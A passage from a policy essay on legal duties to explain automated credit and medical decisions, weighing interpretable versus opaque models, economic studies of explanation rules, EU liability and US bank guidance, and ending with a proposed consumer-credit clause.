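The argument depends heavily on the $2 million. If an interpretable model predicts just as well, the lender loses very little by using one, and an unqualified duty to explain barely reduces accuracy.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data, that is, tables of meaningful facts such as income and past payments. She has often found no significant difference between complex and simple models once the data are well prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the errors they found in the data. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the commercial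 tool in the *Loomis* case, which uses more than 130 factors.

Later work on tabular data broadly supports her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

On credit data, a simple model can do worse than a complex one. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compared boosted trees that used 518 variables with a linear model that used five. The linear model's squared prediction error was 18% higher. In one version of the test, each model approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. In good economic conditions, the linear model approved 63% of the people who went on to default, while the boosted trees approved 53%. The linear model also approved slightly fewer of those who repaid.

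If 10,000 of a lender's applicants would default and each default costs $2,000, a difference of that size means the linear model's additional bad loans cost almost $2 million. But interpretable models can be much more complex than a five-variable linear model. An additive model could use 20 variables and give each its own curve, and an applicant could still see how every variable affected her score. The 18% is therefore better attributed to the linear model's extreme simplicity than to its interpretability.

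The loss is probably larger for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The loss is larger still for free text, because the language models whose circuits researchers can trace completely are small and far less capable than commercial ones.

A lender can use free text without letting a language model make the decision. The model could read the bank statements and fill in a form with the applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and a scorecard could make the decision from the form. The applicant could check the form against her own documents, so it would matter much less that nobody knows how the model read them. The lender would lose any useful signals in the text that the form leaves out, but those include signals such as spelling,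 which it probably shouldn't use anyway.

### Economic models in which strict rules do harm

Blattner and her colleagues used their credit data to study a regulator that can understand only a simple summary of a lender's model. The regulator wants accurate predictions and a smaller gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants. It can make the lender use a simple model, or it can allow a complex one and impose conditions on the summary.

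They prove that, when the two sides disagree about what the model should predict, the complex model is better for the regulator if and only if

error(f − f\*) < error(f\*)

Here f is the prediction the lender prefers, f\* is the one the regulator prefers, and the error is what a summary with a few variables misses. In other words, the regulator should allow the complex model if the difference between f and f\* is easier to summarise than f\* itself.

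To test this, they used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They summarised the boosted trees' scores with a five-variable linear formula whose weights had to match values set by the regulator. A general summary used the variables that best predicted repayment, while a targeted one used those that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority.

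| Lender's model | Squared prediction error | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no conditions | 0.0934 | 4.5 points |
| Linear model with five variables | 0.1103 | 1.8 points |
| Boosted trees, conditions on a general summary | 0.1025 | 0.9 points |
| Boosted trees, conditions on a targeted summary | 0.1031 | Close to zero |

Requiring the simple model thus gave worse predictions and a larger gap than regulating the complex one through a summary. But the targeted conditions removed more than half of the boosted trees' advantage in accuracy.

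This is a good argument against requiring very simple models as a way to control a lender's overall behaviour, but it has little to do with explaining individual refusals. The woman with the false missed payment learns nothing about her own case from five weights in a regulator's formula, and the lender could accept the regulator's conditions and still rerun her file.

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, a paper first titled "Sell Me the Blackbox!", reach a more surprising conclusion. They imagine two firms that compete for customers, and give each customer this benefit from buying:

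u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

V is the value of having the product at all, q is its quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from a poor explanation. The distance |x − e| measures how badly the firm's way of explaining suits this customer, t is how much that mismatch matters to customers, and ξ is how complete the explanation is, from 0 to 1.

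A more complete explanation helps customers directly by shrinking the last term. It also removes a difference between the firms, because a customer who gets a full explanation from both no longer minds which firm provides it. The firms then have to compete harder on price.

Suppose t is $100 and the firms explain their decisions in completely different ways. When customers choose mainly by explanation, the model gives a price of $100 with no explanation, $10 with one that is 90% complete, and zero with a full one. If quality costs each firm $1 per person in the market, both firms lose money under full explanation, so they leave the market and nobody gets the product.

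With these numbers, though, the firms break even when explanations are 98% complete, and total welfare rises up to that point. The example therefore supports a demanding duty that stops just short of full explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues find that society is generally at least as well off with mandatory explanations as with optional ones, although a mandate adds nothing where customers care little about explanations. According to the abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

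The 2022 model also leaves out the main reason for an explanation duty. It assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, so nobody is refused or needs to contest a mistake. It also assumes that explanations cost nothing to produce and don't affect accuracy, and it doesn't distinguish faithful explanations from false ones. The model shows that explanation rules can affect prices and competition, but a legislature can't use it to decide how much a refused applicant should learn.

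### Other reasons to choose a model that people can understand

Companies also want to understand their models so that they can fix them. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Such a model could fail at a hospital with different equipment. Data-entry mistakes are also easier to notice when people can see how each item affects the result. If staff enter 130 items per questionnaire and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

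In the lender's calculation, easier debugging reduces G. If it saves $1 million a year, the opaque model's advantage under the qualifier falls from $2.5 million to $1.5 million, so the lender still chooses the opaque model. Whoever chooses the design also may not receive the saving. Rudin points out that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers could use a simple public formula instead. The vendor profits from an opaque model whose mistakes harm the hospital or the prisoner.

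Demand from customers can favour models that are easier to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that banks are wary of models they don't understand, and that poor explainability holds back adoption. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites research in which banks tended to prefer simpler models that were accurate enough. But those banks used interpretability mainly to improve their models and much less to inform applicants, so a bank that understands its model very well can still fail to give a refused applicant a useful explanation.

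Product liability gives developers in the EU a stronger reason to be able to explain their models. A developer that can't say what its model did will find it hard to rebut the new directive's presumptions for technically complex cases. A court must also presume a defect if the developer fails to produce evidence that the court has properly ordered.

Suppose the developer of a diagnostic tool faces ten claims a year for $400,000 each. If the presumptions raise the number it loses from two to five, opacity costs it another $1.2 million a year, about half of the $2.5 million advantage in the example. Interpretable models carry a liability cost too, because claimants can find their defects more easily, but the presumptions partly offset that disadvantage. The presumptions give lenders no incentive to avoid opaque models, since the directive doesn't cover refused loans.

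The evidence that explanation duties change companies' choice of model is indirect. Mohammadi and colleagues write that American rules on giving reasons pushed the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on models that generate clearer reasons. Górski reports that legal requirements are one of the main reasons organisations adopt internal rules on explanation, and that users of legal AI tools put effectiveness first in at least one survey. Both accounts suggest that companies respond to the law, but they don't measure the effect by comparing the models that similar companies chose with and without a duty to explain, let alone with and without a feasibility qualifier.

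A researcher could compare the models of Korean lenders before and after January 2026 with those of lenders in a country whose law didn't change. The result might be hard to interpret, because the Korean government has suspended fines and lenders may be waiting to see how strictly it will apply the clause.

### Removing the qualifier, or banning unexplainable systems

The simplest change is to delete "where technically feasible". *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) reports the view of legal scholars Selbst and Powles that a company may not lawfully deploy a system under the GDPR if explaining it is infeasible. On this view, infeasibility is a reason to choose another model, and a company gains nothing by claiming that an explanation is infeasible.

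An unqualified duty to explain works only if the law defines what counts as an explanation and lenders have reason to expect enforcement. Without that definition, a lender can have its language model write a plausible paragraph and claim to have complied. Quebec's requirement to give the factors that "led to" the decision is much harder to satisfy this way.

A ban on unexplainable systems in listed uses would make enforcement easier. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) argues that nobody should use a system for high-stakes decisions if its decisions can't be explained. The French and EU rulings against unexplainable systems already come close to such a ban for some public authorities. Under a ban, a regulator could examine each model once, before anyone is refused, instead of searching thousands of letters for false explanations. This would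 raise P in the lender's calculation.

The regulator would need a test of what counts as unexplainable. It could plant causes of refusal in a model, as a court's expert might, and require the lender's method to find, say, 90% of them. The pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies would know what they had to achieve.

Choosing which uses to list is harder. "High-stakes" is a poor criterion on its own, because a model's errors also do more harm in those uses. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 of every 100 cancers and the best interpretable one detects 85. Banning the opaque model would give patients better explanations, but five more cancers in every 100 would go undetected. Consumer credit is a much better candidate, since interpretable models lose less accuracy there and applicants can often act on an explanation. A legislature should therefore consider how good the interpretable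 substitute is as well as how much harm a wrong decision can do.

### Making companies justify an opaque model

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no company should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. She accepts that this rule could reduce companies' participation in useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. Her weaker alternative would only require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

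Either rule would help prevent the most perverse result in the lender's calculation, in which the lender chooses a less accurate model because nobody has to explain it. The lender would have to show that the opaque model predicts better. Under the strict version, though, a developer could keep an opaque model that is only 0.1% more accurate, because the two models wouldn't have "the same level of performance". A law could instead require an advantage large enough to matter to borrowers or patients, and state the minimum for each use.

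Companies could also compare their model with a deliberately poor interpretable one. The five-variable model in Blattner's study had a legitimate purpose, but a lender could use a similar one to make its opaque model look indispensable. To prevent this, the regulator could let an independent team build a competing model from the same data, with enough time to do it well. That costs money, but the lender needs the comparison only when it introduces or substantially changes a model.

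### Dated standards with scheduled reviews

Another option is to replace the word "feasible" with a list. A regulator would specify which explanations companies must provide for each kind of model and from what date, and would set a date to review the list. It could start by requiring reruns for any model that a lender can query. It could add methods that examine a model's activations once those methods reliably find planted causes in tests.

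With a dated list, lenders and applicants would both know what lenders must explain. The list would also weaken the incentive to hide research, because a company that published a better method would have no new duty until the next review, when its competitors would face the same duty.

The main risk is that the list goes out of date. OSHA depended heavily on industry for evidence of what was feasible, and the European standards under the AI Act are well behind schedule. To protect applicants, a legislature could require companies to use the most advanced methods in accessible research if the regulator misses a review, until that review is complete. Companies would then have a reason to supply evidence promptly, because a delay would leave them with a stricter and less predictable duty.

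### Safeguards in place of an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and his colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, would allow complex models with limited explainability if they perform better and banks manage the risks. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, they suggest limiting their use to certain types of risk or setting an output floor. If the standard method requires $100 million of capital and the bank's own model calculates $60 million, a floor of 72.5% means the bank must hold $72.5 million, however the model reached its figure.

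They also summarise guidance from international insurance supervisors, which includes the option of using a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. A lender could do this by looking for applicants whom the opaque model approves and the scorecard refuses. If many of them had steady rent payments, the lender could add rent payment history to the scorecard. It would get some of the opaque model's accuracy and still be able to explain every decision.

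American bank guidance shows a weakness of relying on safeguards. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to boosted trees. It excludes generative AI because it is new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for it. A lender that uses a language model to refuse applicants therefore gets less specific guidance than one that uses boosted trees, even though the language model is harder to explain.

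Even for models within its scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. That request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

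Capital floors and model reviews mainly protect the bank and the financial system, so a refused applicant needs a different remedy. If a lender couldn't explain an opaque model's refusal, the law could let the applicant demand a second decision from a scorecard and require the lender to honour an approval. The woman in the example would still be refused at first, but she could see from the scorecard that the wrongly recorded missed payment had counted against her, and she would get the loan once she had corrected the record. The lender would keep its opaque model for most applicants and lose some accuracy only when someone contested a refusal.

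### Requiring a legal justification

Górski would give applicants a justification that connects the facts of their case to the relevant law and contract terms. He argues that applicants need this, while technical explanations mostly help developers. Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, not an account of which neurons fired, and a judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a scoring system should meet a similar standard.

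This would largely remove the feasibility problem, because a lender can compare an application with its lending policy without understanding its model. The applicant might also find the answer easier to use than a list of SHAP values.

A good justification can hide the real cause of a decision. Suppose the false missed payment led the model to refuse the woman, and the lender then wrote that her debt repayments, at 35% of her income, exceeded its guideline of 30%. The facts are correct and the guideline may be lawful, but she wouldn't learn about the false entry. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications with the help of expert rules. Justifications would then take little effort to produce, and it could become even easier to write a respectable reason for a decision made on another ground.

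A legislature could reduce this danger by making the stated reasons binding. If the woman brought her repayments below 30% and nothing else in her file got worse, the lender could not refuse her again for something it had left out of its first letter. A lender that expected the missed payment to cause another refusal would then have a good reason to mention it in that letter.

### A possible clause for consumer credit

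These proposals can be combined. For consumer credit, where reruns are cheap and interpretable models are fairly accurate, a clause might read:

> A lender must tell a refused applicant, on request, which realistic changes to her information would probably have changed the decision. The lender may use a model it cannot explain further only if an independent comparison shows that the model is substantially more accurate than the best available interpretable model. Anything the model's developer can do counts as feasible for the lender.

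Courts would argue about "realistic" and "substantially", so the regulator would need to define both and review the definitions on fixed dates. But the clause no longer gives lenders a financial reason to avoid explaining their decisions. In the original example, reruns cost the lender with the opaque model $0.3 million a year. The comparison might cost another $0.2 million, which would bring its spending to $0.5 million, the same as the lender with the scorecard. Its only remaining advantage would be the $2 million it earns through better predictions.
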